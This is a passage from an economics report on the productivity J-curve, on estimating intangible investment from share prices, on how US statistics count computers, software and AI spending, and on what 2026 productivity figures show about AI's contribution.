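| TFP with the asset counted | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In year 2 the company's true output is 80 + 20 = 100, so it is no less productive than before. In year 3 it sells 122 units, using its staff and an asset that supplies 22 units' worth of input. Counting both inputs, productivity is 122 ÷ 122, the same as at the start. Customers do get 22 more units, and output per hour is higher. The statistics are wrong only about the cause, because they record capital deepening as TFP.

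The same table shows why the theory is hard to test early. Measured productivity would have fallen to 80 in year 2 even if the redesign had been useless, so a good investment looks the same as a wasted one until year 3.

For a whole economy the error depends on growth rates. Let h be hidden investment as a share of output. Leaving new hidden assets out of output makes measured growth too low by h times the growth of hidden investment. Leaving existing hidden assets out of inputs makes TFP growth too high by h times the growth of the hidden stock, since in the model both terms have the same weight. Together,

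measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = h × (growth of hidden stock − growth of hidden investment)

Suppose measured investment in a new technology is 2% of output and every dollar of it comes with $1.50 of hidden investment, so h is 3%. Early on, hidden investment grows 40% a year and the stock 20%. The error is

0.03 × (0.20 − 0.40) = −0.006

so measured TFP growth is 0.6 percentage points too low. Later, investment grows only 5% a year while the stock still grows 15%, and measured growth is 0.3 points too high. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, roughly like the letter J. When the two growth rates are equal there is no error, even if hidden investment is large. Spending on research and development (R&D) comes close to this, because companies have invested in it steadily for decades.

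### Estimating hidden investment from share prices

Since accounts don't record these assets, economists usually estimate their value from stock prices. *A New Approach to the Valuation of Intangible Capital* (Cummins 2005) describes the simplest method, subtracting a company's tangible assets from its market value and treating the remainder as intangible capital. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson refine this by comparing many companies to estimate how much market value goes with each extra dollar of a particular asset. If a dollar of computers goes with $3 of market value, they infer that it comes with $2 of hidden assets.

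These estimates can be large and imprecise. In *Intangible Assets*, Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002) found that a dollar of computer capital was associated with as much as $11.80 of market value, with a standard error of about $4 and a 95% range of roughly $4 to $20. The estimates also depend on what else researchers control for. In the 2018 paper, a dollar of R&D capital was associated with $2.89 of market value in the simplest comparison, but only $1.85 after controls for spending on organisation and lasting differences between companies.

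In the 2021 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed, after counting the intangibles that accompanied computer hardware and software. If that whole gap had opened after 1995, official figures would have understated TFP growth by an average of about 0.7 percentage points a year. This large correction depends partly on judgement, because the researchers tried a set of multipliers for software that they considered plausible.

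A share-price bubble can distort such estimates badly. A company with $100 million of computers, $500 million of other recorded assets and a market value of $800 million would have $200 million of hidden assets by this method. If investors have overvalued the company by 25%, its true value is $640 million and its hidden assets are worth only $40 million, so the estimate is five times the true figure.

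Comparing companies within the same year removes the effect of a bubble that raises all share prices equally. It doesn't help when investors overpay mainly for companies with a lot of technology, as they did in 1999. *The Stock Market and Investment in the New Economy* (Bond and Cummins, 2000) described the dispute near the peak between those who thought intangible investment explained why companies were worth so much more than their buildings and machines, and those who doubted it. The crash gave some support to the doubters, since trained staff and good procedures do not vanish when shares fall. The data behind the $11.80 estimate ended in 1997, before the worst excesses, but share prices were already rising fast by then. Market power causes a similar problem even without a bubble, because a company that can overcharge its customers is worth more than its assets cost.

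The same ambiguity affects AI companies today. Wang and Chen note that a gap between a share's price and its estimated value may reflect mispricing or intangibles that the estimate left out. It would be circular to use the price to measure the intangibles and then use the intangibles to justify the price.

*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to listed companies in five countries from 2006 to 2020. It found that official figures understated US TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year because of software, and by 1.6 points in 2019 when R&D and organisational capital were added. The errors were much smaller in France, Germany, Japan and Britain. Only in Britain did organisational capital produce a clear J-curve, with growth understated by up to 0.8 points and then overstated after 2018.

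Their American result is the most important and the most doubtful. They had no software figures for individual companies, so they mostly assigned each company its industry's average ratio of software to total assets. The estimate therefore cannot show whether companies with unusually large amounts of software are worth more than their direct competitors. When a country's result implied negative hidden investment, they treated it as an anomaly and usually substituted the average for all five countries. They report that using zero would not change their conclusions. High American share prices may also have other causes, such as the worldwide dominance of a few technology companies.

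The American error also had not turned positive by the end of the data, so the later upswing of the J is missing. Bounfour and colleagues attribute this to US companies' growing intangible investment, which hid the returns on what they had built before. That is possible, but the theory needs the upswing to distinguish useful reorganisation from waste.

### What companies report about AI

The most detailed evidence of a J-curve for AI comes from factories. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang, Zachary Kroff and Brynjolfsson used US Census Bureau data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable at first. They accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people, which suggests they were changing how they worked. Factories that had adopted AI before 2017 later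 grew faster than others.

Older businesses suffered most. About a third of their losses came from giving up structured management practices, such as tracking production targets, that had worked well before. Managers could avoid this part of the loss.

The size of the initial loss is very uncertain. A simple comparison put it at 1.3 percentage points, while a method that corrects for companies choosing whether to adopt AI put it at around 60, which is hard to believe for a typical factory. The later gains apply only to factories that survived. If 100 factories adopt AI, 20 close because of it, and the other 80 produce 10% more than they otherwise would, the whole group produces 0.80 × 1.10 = 0.88 times as much as it would have without AI. The study covers technologies in use by 2021, before generative AI, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots and agents.

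Newer surveys cover generative AI but rely on managers' impressions. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

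These answers fit the early part of a J-curve only loosely, because measured productivity should fall at that stage and most of the executives noticed no change. The fall might be too small to notice, or the firms may not have begun to reorganise. Daly thinks many have not. Her example is lenders that use AI to review documents and check finished loan applications, which she compares to installing an electric motor without rearranging the factory floor.

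Some gains come without reorganisation or a long wait. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) and found that access to an AI assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average. But AI can help answer customers' questions without changing the rest of the job, and a call centre that already measures every conversation is an unusually easy place to add it.

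### Whether AI will take less time than electricity or computers

Several of the old causes of delay are weaker now. Electrification required utilities to build power stations and run wires to every factory, and even in 1919 factories generated the electricity for more than 40% of their motor power themselves. AI reaches most offices over the internet, on computers they already own. Adoption has been fast. Workers can give AI instructions in ordinary language, so they can try a new use without waiting for a software project.

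AI can also do part of the reorganising. Much of the hidden investment in the 1990s was the work of programmers and consultants who connected old databases, rewrote software and documented procedures. AI agents now do much of this work. If hidden investment costs $4 for every dollar of equipment and AI halves it, the total cost falls from $5 to $3, and a company can finish sooner. This is the best reason to doubt that AI will take as long to pay off as computers did.

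Even with AI, some parts of reorganisation depend on agreement between people. A bank that wants AI to decide on loans has to settle who is responsible for a wrong decision, how a rejected customer can appeal, and what its regulator will accept. Until it does, it will probably keep a human check at every old step, and the slowest check will limit how much time AI saves. Hospitals have the same problem with more at stake. Workers also need enough skill to notice when AI is wrong, and they may lose that skill if they stop doing the work themselves.

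Rapid progress can delay the payoff. Daly suggests that companies may be so busy acquiring and learning new tools that they don't rethink their business. Waiting can also be sensible, because a company that spent a year redesigning its work around a chatbot in 2024 might have had to start again once agents could do the whole task.

Reorganisation that becomes outdated so quickly is worth less. Bounfour and colleagues assume that organisational capital loses 40% of its value a year. After three years,

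0.6³ ≈ 0.22

or 22% of it is left, and after ten years less than 1%. If that rate is anywhere near right, a company can't reorganise in 2026 and collect most of the benefit in 2036. Either the gains arrive within a few years or the company has to keep paying. Very long delays make sense only if organisational knowledge lasts much longer than this, or if the really valuable changes come at the end of the wait, as they did in factories.

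The delay will probably be shorter than the forty years electricity took, and it will vary widely between industries. Software companies and call centres can measure results quickly and undo mistakes easily. Banks and hospitals can do neither, and because such services are a large part of the economy, they may determine when any gain appears in national statistics.

### Evidence that would count against a J-curve for AI

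The J-curve explanation cannot be disproved without a deadline, because any bad year can be counted as another year of investment. If it is right, companies that began using AI in 2023 or 2024 and spent the most time redesigning their work should have higher output per hour by about 2030 than similar companies that did not. The comparison has to include companies that closed. If the early and thorough adopters are no further ahead by then, the hidden asset probably never existed.

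The explanation also implies a large amount of staff time. For official growth to be a full percentage point too low for three years in a row, hidden investment has to rise by 1% of GDP each year and reach 3%, even before allowing for what the earlier hidden assets contribute. If all of it is staff time, and pay makes up 60% of GDP, that is

3% ÷ 60% = 5%

of all paid hours, or two hours in a forty-hour week for every worker in the country, spent on building new ways of working. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for only about an hour and a half a week on average, and most of that was presumably ordinary use. Their staff may do more of the redesigning, but surveys of training and working time could find out. If people are not spending the hours, weak productivity figures can't be hiding an investment of that size.

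The theory can be tested on economy-wide data when AI investment slows. If it is right, measured TFP growth should then rise as companies stop diverting staff and start using what they have built. If TFP growth instead stayed the same or fell for several years, without a recession or some other obvious cause, that would be strong evidence against the theory. A rapid rise in productivity while companies were still increasing their spending on reorganisation would also be strong evidence against it, because it would mean that AI pays off without the long wait that electricity required.

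## How official statistics count computers, software and AI

How much a technology seems to add to productivity depends partly on how statisticians count it. US agencies began adjusting computer prices for quality in 1985 and counting software as investment in 1999. Both changes raised measured growth, and the delay in counting software helps explain why economists took until about 2000 to agree that productivity had accelerated. AI raises similar problems, but it also raises a further one because US companies import most of the equipment in their data centres. Building data centres therefore adds far less to GDP than companies spend on them.

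### A better computer at the same price

Until 1985 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, assumed that computer prices never changed. If businesses spent 10% more on computers, BEA recorded 10% more computers, however much faster the new models were. In December 1985, after working with IBM, BEA switched to a quality-adjusted price index, which records a fall in price when a product improves but still sells for the same amount. Economists build such an index by comparing many models and estimating how much buyers pay for extra speed or memory.

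Suppose a company buys 100 computers at $2,000 each in two successive years, and the second year's model does 25% more. The company spends the same amount both times, but the price of a given amount of computing has fallen to

1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.80

of what it was, so real investment has risen by 25%. Under the old assumption it would not have risen at all.

The difference was enormous in the late 1990s. Real computer investment grew almost 36% a year, but without quality adjustment it would have grown only as fast as spending, at 7.1%. If computers made up 1% of GDP and American factories built them all, the adjustment would have added

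0.01 × (35.6 − 7.1) ≈ 0.29

percentage points a year to GDP growth. The actual effect was smaller because many of the computers came from abroad.

Quality adjustment created a new problem because BEA valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. Computers had been much more expensive in the base year, so their rapid growth counted for too much in later years' GDP growth. The economist Karl Whelan showed that US GDP grew 4.5% in 1998 at 1995 prices, but 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices.

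In January 1996 BEA moved to "chain-type" measures, which weight products by the prices of the current and previous years. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) lists this among the improvements economists needed to analyse the effect of computers. The change initially made the acceleration harder to see because it lowered measured growth for the early 1990s.

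### Software becomes an investment

Before October 1999, BEA treated most software that companies bought as a running cost, like paper or electricity. Suppose a bank buys $100 of software and sells $1,000 of services to households. Under the old rule, these transactions added $1,000 to GDP, because the software counted as an input to the bank's services. Under the new rule, they add $1,100, because software that lasts several years counts as a final product, as a new building does. BEA also began to count programs that companies write for themselves, valuing them at their production cost.

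The change raised the level of GDP, but it raised growth only because software was growing faster than everything else. The effect on growth is roughly

software's share of GDP × (growth of software − growth of other output)

Doms puts real growth in software investment at 19.1% a year in 1995–2000. If software was 1.5% of GDP and other output grew 4% a year, counting it added

0.015 × (19.1 − 4.0) ≈ 0.23

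percentage points a year. Programmers had been producing this software all along, and the old figures had missed it. TFP growth rose by less than output growth did, because the software also became part of the capital that companies used.

### Prices that hardly moved

Statisticians measured computer prices much better than the prices of software or communications equipment.

| Yearly change, 1995–2000 | Spending | Official price | Real investment |
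|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | +7.1% | −21.0% | +35.6% |
| Communications equipment | +15.5% | −3.4% | +19.6% |
| Software | +18.5% | −0.5% | +19.1% |

The figure for communications equipment is hard to believe, since fibre-optic systems were improving even faster than computers. Doms cites estimates that prices for the chips in communications equipment fell 23.7% a year in the late 1990s, and that prices for local network equipment fell at double-digit rates. If prices for all communications equipment fell 9% a year, real investment grew 27% a year (1.155 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 1.27) instead of 19.6%.

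The official software price index implied that a buyer in 1993 would have needed only 8% more money to be as well off as a buyer in about 2004. Doms thought this figure was far too low, because Windows 95 came out and web browsers came into general use between those years. But a separate study found that the price of Microsoft Office fell only about 5% a year between 1993 and 2001, so software prices probably did not fall as fast as computer prices.

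David Byrne and Carol Corrado later rebuilt the price indexes for all three categories in *ICT Asset Prices* (2017). They found that prices had fallen faster than the official figures showed, and that the error continued long after the dot-com boom. For some products it got worse. Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated that the prices of Intel's computer processors fell 42% a year between 2009 and 2013, while the official index fell 6% a year.

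### How a price error moves productivity between industries

When statisticians underestimate the fall in equipment prices, they credit productivity gains to the wrong companies. Equipment makers produce more than the figures show, so their true total factor productivity (TFP) growth is higher than measured. The companies that buy the equipment have more capital than the figures show but no more output, so their true TFP growth is lower than measured.

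Suppose official figures show equipment prices falling 3% a year when they are falling 10%. Equipment makers account for 2% of business output, and the equipment in use earns 3% of business income. Once companies have replaced their old equipment, correcting the error adds 7 points to the measured growth of both equipment production and the stock of equipment in use.

| Effect of the correction, percentage points a year | Equipment made in the US | Equipment imported |
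|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | +0.14 | 0 |
| Capital deepening | +0.21 | +0.21 |
| TFP of equipment makers | +0.14 | 0 |
| TFP of equipment users | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| National TFP | −0.07 | −0.21 |

The correction shifts some of the apparent credit for the 1990s boom from using technology well to producing it. Some of the TFP growth that economists found outside the technology industries in those years may have been capital deepening.

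The imported case is closer to AI because foreign factories make most of the accelerators. If the official index misses some of their improvement, US companies will appear to produce more with little extra capital, which would look the same as a TFP gain from using AI.

### When could economists have known?

Even with perfect figures, economists could not have been confident of the acceleration much before the end of 1999, because productivity growth is so erratic. Suppose random swings in yearly growth are typically 1.3 percentage points. The average over several years is then uncertain by 1.3 divided by the square root of the number of years, and an acceleration should be at least twice that to stand out. An increase of 1.3 points passes this test after four years:

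2 × 1.3 ÷ √4 = 1.3

An increase of 1.05 points, as in Oliner and Sichel's early estimates, takes about six years to stand out. By the same arithmetic, an acceleration of either size that began in 2025 would first stand out between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030.

In 1996 Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, correctly argued that productivity must be growing faster than the official figures showed, because profits were high and inflation was low even though wages were rising. Corrado and her colleague Lawrence Slifman found that the official figures showed output per hour in unincorporated businesses falling for years. They thought this implausible and suspected that the statistics were missing output.

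The published numbers changed more slowly. The 1999 revision, which added software, raised measured growth for the whole decade and was one reason Gordon's estimate of the underlying acceleration kept rising between 1999 and the end of 2000. Rochelle Edge, Thomas Laubach and John Williams found in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (2007) that forecasters hardly changed their long-run productivity forecasts until the end of the decade.

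Later revisions removed some of the measured productivity gain. In August 2001 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of productivity growth in 2000 from 4.3% to 3.0%, largely because BEA had found that companies spent less on software than it had thought. According to Doms, the December 2003 revision also reduced the estimated fall in real IT investment in 2001 from 7.2% to 2.7%. The revised data still showed that productivity growth had accelerated, but the first estimate for any single year could be badly wrong.

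Economists took about 13 years after Solow's remark to reach a consensus on what computers had contributed. Highfill and Samuels say this was because economists needed more years of data, better statistics and new research, and because the production and use of computers also had to speed up. Better measurement alone would therefore not have resolved the paradox in 1990.

### The dispute over missing digital output

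Productivity growth slowed again in the mid-2000s, just as smartphones, search engines and social media were spreading. Some economists and technology executives thought the slowdown was an illusion, because people were getting valuable new services free and GDP mostly counts what people pay for.

Chad Syverson worked out how much output would have to be missing in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). Output per hour had grown 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 and 1.3% a year in the following eleven years. Without the slowdown it would have been higher by a factor of

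(1.028 ÷ 1.013)¹¹ ≈ 1.18

In an $18 trillion economy, that is about $3 trillion a year, or more than $9,000 for every American. The largest estimate he found of the value of free internet services was less than a third of that. The slowdown also happened in dozens of countries, and it was no worse in those where digital technology was more important.

In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf corrected the official figures for technology products and found that the slowdown in output per hour became slightly larger. This happened because the official figures had missed even more output before 2004, when American factories made more of the equipment. For example, suppose the price error was 5 percentage points a year when domestic production of the equipment was 3% of output, and 7 points when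 that share had shrunk to 1%. Correcting the error would add 0.15 percentage points to annual growth in the earlier period but only 0.07 in the later one, even though the price error was larger.

Byrne and colleagues also argued that people get most of the benefit of free services outside work. Someone who uses a free map to find a restaurant has a better evening, but this does not make businesses more efficient.

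The best evidence on the other side comes from asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service. In experiments that Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers published in 2019, the median American wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year. Multiplying that by 200 million users gives $3.5 trillion, enough to fill Syverson's gap. But GDP doesn't count this kind of benefit for other goods either. A household might demand $20,000 a year to live without running water, and GDP includes only its water bill. The experiments are good evidence that people gain far more from the internet than GDP shows, but they do little to establish that businesses' productivity was growing faster than measured.

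### Following $100 of servers through GDP

Suppose an American company buys $100 of servers for a US data centre, and $70 of that pays for imported equipment. Business investment rises by $100. GDP measures only what the country itself produces, so statisticians then subtract the $70:

$100 − $70 = $30

This subtraction only removes the value of imported equipment that statisticians had already added as part of investment. The imported equipment therefore has no direct effect on GDP, although people often think the subtraction means that imports make GDP smaller. The remaining $30 is American work, such as assembly, installation and the distributor's margin.

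Imports matter much less once the servers are running. We assume they earn $35 in the next year from households that pay for an AI service, and we ignore electricity and other running costs.

| $ | Year of purchase | Next year, in use | Next year, idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Imports | −70 | 0 | 0 |
| Services sold to households | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Contribution to GDP | 30 | 35 | 0 |

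The $35 counts in full even though most of the equipment came from abroad. The table also shows why a building boom must keep getting bigger to keep adding to growth. If the company buys $100 of servers every year, the purchases contribute $30 to each year's GDP but add nothing to growth after the first year.

### What the data-centre boom has added

Furman applied this reasoning to the whole country. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre buildings was 1.3% of GDP above its 2015–2022 trend. Furman assumed that companies import about 90% of the computers and 80% of the communications equipment but only 10% of the construction, for an average of 75%. That leaves

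1.3% × 0.25 ≈ 0.3%

of GDP, which is also what the Federal Reserve's model gives after allowing for effects on other spending and interest rates. Trade data suggest that the import share could be even higher. At 85%, the direct contribution would be only 0.2%.

Rising share prices have added about the same amount by making people richer and more willing to spend. In the model, an end to both booms would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after. None of these figures includes any gain from using AI.

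Doms found that IT investment contributed about three-quarters of a percentage point to growth in each year from 1998 to 2000. Furman's 0.3, by contrast, is the total effect on the level of GDP after more than two years, or about 0.13 points a year. On an annual basis, the dot-com boom therefore contributed nearly six times as much.

That overstates the difference, because Doms did not subtract imports. Including imports, the AI build-out added 1.3% of GDP in two and a quarter years, or almost 0.6 points a year, not far below the figure for 1998–2000. The two figures are still not quite comparable, because Furman counts only spending above its earlier trend, while Doms counts all growth in IT investment, including software. But imports clearly account for much of the gap. American companies also bought foreign computers in the 1990s, so the net contribution then was less than three-quarters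 of a point.

| Estimate | Size | After subtracting imports? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doms, 1998–2000 | About 0.75 points a year | No | Growth from all IT investment |
| Fortune (2025), citing Furman, first half of 2025 | 92% of GDP growth | No | Growth from IT equipment and software |
| Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), citing Fed economists, first quarter of 2026 | 0.73 points, at an annual rate | Yes | Growth from software, data centres, power and computers |
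| Furman, mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | 0.3% in total | Yes | Level of GDP compared with no data-centre boom |

Furman himself doubted at the time that the US economy would have stood still in early 2025 without AI, though the 92% figure led some people to think so. He reasoned that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown more. The figure also did not account for the imports that came with the investment.

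In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Fed economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) estimate the AI buildout's contribution to growth in a single quarter, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. The contribution was nearly 1.2 percentage points before subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. They stress that the result swings from quarter to quarter with imports. They also had to include all software, whether or not it was related to AI.

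### Chips, models and programs

The US national accounts have no line for AI. Accelerators are part of "computers and peripheral equipment", along with ordinary office computers, and data-centre buildings are in a separate construction series. To isolate AI, economists usually extend the trend from before 2023 and treat anything above it as AI spending. Soto and colleagues warn that this method becomes less reliable over time because other trends affect the same figures.

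Prices are a second difficulty. The cost of computing power on leading AI chips has fallen steeply, but memory chips have become more expensive, as Carollo and colleagues report. If the price of a given amount of AI computing falls 25% in a year and the official index shows no change, the true quantity is a third larger than recorded (1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33). This would barely affect GDP, because statisticians would underestimate imports as well as investment. The error would mostly appear in TFP, as in the earlier example of imported equipment.

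BEA does not treat AI as a separate type of asset, but it already counts much of the spending on AI as investment in software or R&D. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) explain this with three simple cases in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*.

| Case | What enters GDP |
|---|---|
| A telecom company pays $100 for a customer-service program that uses AI | $100 of software investment |
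| The telecom company does the research and writes the program itself | $50 of R&D investment and $50 of software investment |
| A software company pays $25 to use an AI code generator for three months, then sells a program for $100 | $100 of software investment, of which $25 is the AI provider's contribution |

Training a model is closest to the second case. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, says that statisticians treat much of the cost of developing a model, redesigning a business around it and retraining staff as an operating cost. This is true of the redesign and retraining, which are among the uncounted intangibles behind the J-curve. But it understates how much of the model's development counts as investment, because BEA includes research and in-house software even when the company's own accounts treat them as expenses.

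A bigger problem may be how long models last. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model that nobody wants two years later, while statisticians assume that it loses 20% of its value a year. The national accounts will still include $640 million of capital that is worth nothing, which will lower measured TFP.

Valuing software by its cost works badly when AI writes the code. Suppose a program used to take 100 hours of a programmer's time at $80 an hour, or $8,000. With an AI agent, the same program takes 10 hours and $200 in fees, or $1,000. If a company writes the program for its own use, recorded investment falls by seven-eighths even though the company gets the same program. If it uses the savings to write eight such programs for $8,000, recorded investment does not change. A price index could correct this, but only if it tracks the cost of a finished program rather than programmers'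 pay.

The problem is milder in the third case, software that companies sell. Highfill and colleagues note that any time the code generator saves should raise the software company's profit, so the gain is counted in GDP, but nobody can identify it as coming from AI. If competition then forces the company to cut its price from $100 to $60, the gain goes to its customers, and the statistics will record it only if the price index reflects that the program is as good as before.

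### Free chatbots

A free chatbot can use a lot of labour and computing and add nothing to GDP. Suppose an AI developer spends $10 million on rented computing and $5 million on staff to serve users who pay nothing. The developer's contribution to GDP is its sales minus what it buys from other companies:

$0 − $10 million = −$10 million

The company that rents out the computing contributes $10 million to GDP, so the total is zero. But the staff's hours still count as work, so the free service slightly lowers measured output per hour. If users paid $15 million for the same answers, GDP would be $15 million higher.

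Official statistics capture more of the value of free chatbots when people use them at work. If a free chatbot helps an accountant finish more tax returns, the extra returns count toward the firm's sales, and the gain appears as higher total factor productivity (TFP) in accounting.

How much private use matters depends on how much people value it. If 200 million Americans each got $20 a month of unpaid benefit, the total would be $48 billion a year, or 0.15% of GDP. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT appeared, this would have added less than 0.04 percentage points a year to growth. A benefit of $100 a month would have added almost 0.2 percentage points a year, enough to matter but still small compared with the gap Syverson calculated.

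Adjusting AI for quality could produce far larger numbers. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, put the output of the US AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025, and estimate that it was growing by roughly 2,600% a year after quality adjustment. At 0.8% of GDP, a simple calculation gives

0.008 × 2,600 ≈ 21

percentage points of extra GDP growth in a single year. BEA's chain-type formula would give a smaller figure, but it would probably still be several points. The absurd result resembles Whelan's 37%, and it has a similar cause, since a tiny sector with an enormous growth rate can dominate the total.

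Their estimate depends mainly on faster chips, more data centres and better algorithms, which is a reasonable way to measure how much AI computing the country can do. But if a new model answers the same question with a twentieth of the computing, the customer still gets one answer. A price index for GDP should count an improvement by its value to buyers, which has almost certainly grown much more slowly.

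### Plans to count AI separately

In June 2026 BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised that the agency would publish experimental statistics that year on how much AI production contributes to the economy, including data-centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. After an executive order of 29 September, BEA began calling the technology "super intelligence" and still listed the statistics as planned for 2026. Britain's Office for National Statistics is preparing a similar account.

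Such a "satellite" account brings together activities that are spread across many industries in the main accounts. BEA would choose the relevant products, estimate what share of each is AI, and trace that share to the industries that produced it. Estimating the AI share is the hardest step, because no US product category is solely for AI. Official R&D surveys have identified AI research separately since 2019, which should help.

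The 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP, introduces AI as a distinct asset, according to Coyle and Poquiz in *Making AI Count*. For countries that already count AI models as software or research, this would mostly reclassify spending without changing GDP.

Surveys of AI use also need improvement. In 2022, 24.6% of US companies said they did not know whether they used AI, up from 6.7% in 2018. The questions and answer choices also changed between surveys. Highfill and Samuels recommend keeping them the same from year to year and reporting more detail by industry, so that researchers can check whether heavy users of AI become more productive.

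A satellite account would show how much of the existing total comes from AI, but it would not change official productivity growth. Changing the official figure would require better price indexes for chips, software and AI services. As a first step, BEA has added quality-adjusted prices for cloud computing from 451 Research, a private data company. Prices for AI services are harder to measure because a new model may cost more per token but use fewer tokens for the same job.

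## What productivity statistics show about AI by late 2026

US output per hour has grown faster since the pandemic than it did in the 2010s, though not as fast as in the late 1990s. The faster growth began before many companies used generative AI, and most evidence suggests that AI has contributed little so far. Economists disagree about whether the faster growth is the start of a lasting boom, as it was in 1996, or a temporary effect of slow hiring. The Federal Reserve and the Congressional Budget Office have to make decisions without knowing which it is.

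### The latest figures

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in that quarter, because output rose 3.7% while hours worked rose only 0.1%.

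| Period | Growth in output per hour, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1973–95 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2003 | 3.1 |
| 2007–19 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

The newest numbers will change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first published the yearly figure of 2.1% in early November, before the Bureau of Economic Analysis revised third-quarter GDP growth up by almost a percentage point. If the estimate of hours stays the same, the yearly figure will probably rise by two or three tenths of a point. Earlier in 2026, BLS cut its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which helped raise average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%.

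The increase from 1.5% to 2.2% could still be chance. With the same random swings as in the calculation for the 1990s, typically 1.3 percentage points a year, an acceleration that has lasted six and three-quarter years has to be at least

2 × 1.3 ÷ √6.75 ≈ 1.0

point to stand out. An acceleration of 0.7 points would need almost 14 years.

### How hard people and machines are working

Output per hour can rise because people work harder or because companies run their machines for more hours a day. Neither is a technical improvement. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco therefore publishes total factor productivity (TFP) with and without an adjustment for "utilisation":

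adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth in utilisation

Nobody measures effort directly, so Fernald (2014), in *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity*, estimates it from the length of the working week. A company that suddenly needs more output usually keeps its staff longer, asks them to work harder and adds shifts at the same time. Statistics record the longer hours, and Fernald uses them to infer the other two changes. Annual data show how much extra output each industry tends to get when hours per worker rise, beyond what the additional hours and capital explain. Fernald removes slow trends in the working week, then applies those ratios to quarterly data.

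Suppose hours per worker rise 1% above trend, and in the past each such 1% rise came with 1.5% of unexplained extra output. If TFP grew 1.1%, adjusted TFP fell 0.4%.

That is close to what happened. According to the newest figures in the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), dated 10 August, TFP grew 1.1% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, while adjusted TFP fell 0.42%. The four-quarter averages for all US businesses break down as follows.

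| Year to second quarter of 2026 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| More capital per hour and better worker skills | 0.9 |
| Harder use of workers and equipment | 1.5 |
| Adjusted TFP | −0.4 |
| Growth in output per hour | 2.0 |

These figures show no contribution to productivity growth from better technology and methods. The International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) also reports Federal Reserve research attributing much of the recent gain to investment and heavier use of equipment and labour.

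A single year of this series is weak evidence, however. Adjusted TFP grew at an annual rate of 2.35% in the third quarter of 2025 and fell at a 2.19% rate in the second quarter of 2026, and technology can't have reversed so quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since raised its estimate of second-quarter productivity growth from 1.4% to 2.1%. If the full revision carried over to adjusted TFP, the decline over the year would have been about 0.2% instead of 0.4%.

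The adjustment is also least reliable for recent quarters, because nobody knows yet whether a longer working week will be temporary. And it could hide some gains from AI. If AI made employees more productive and companies responded by having them work longer hours instead of hiring, Fernald's method would count part of the gain as harder work.

### Does 2026 resemble 1996?

*Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), by Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster of the San Francisco Fed, looks for signs of a boom using a regime-switching model, which assumes that the economy stays in a high-growth or low-growth state for long periods. Because growth also varies randomly from quarter to quarter, one good quarter barely raises the estimated probability of being in the high-growth state, while several good years raise it a lot.

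With data to the end of 2025, the model's estimated probability of high growth was 57% based on output per hour but only 21% based on adjusted TFP, and neither figure is strong evidence of a boom.

Abdelrahman and Foerster were cautiously optimistic because the 1990s boom began with a similar gap between the two measures. From about mid-1996, output per hour accelerated more than TFP did. When they gave the model data only up to 1997, both probabilities were rising and the one based on output per hour was higher, but neither was conclusive. Economists at the time were even less certain because they lacked the revised data that the model used. Daly notes that the figures published in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration, although later revisions put its start before 1995.

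This comparison shows that a boom can start with mixed signals, but not how often mixed signals lead to a boom. Output per hour can run ahead of TFP during any surge of investment, including a wasteful one. Suppose a boom is coming a quarter of the time, and this pattern appears before 80% of booms but also in 40% of ordinary periods. After seeing the pattern, the probability of a boom is

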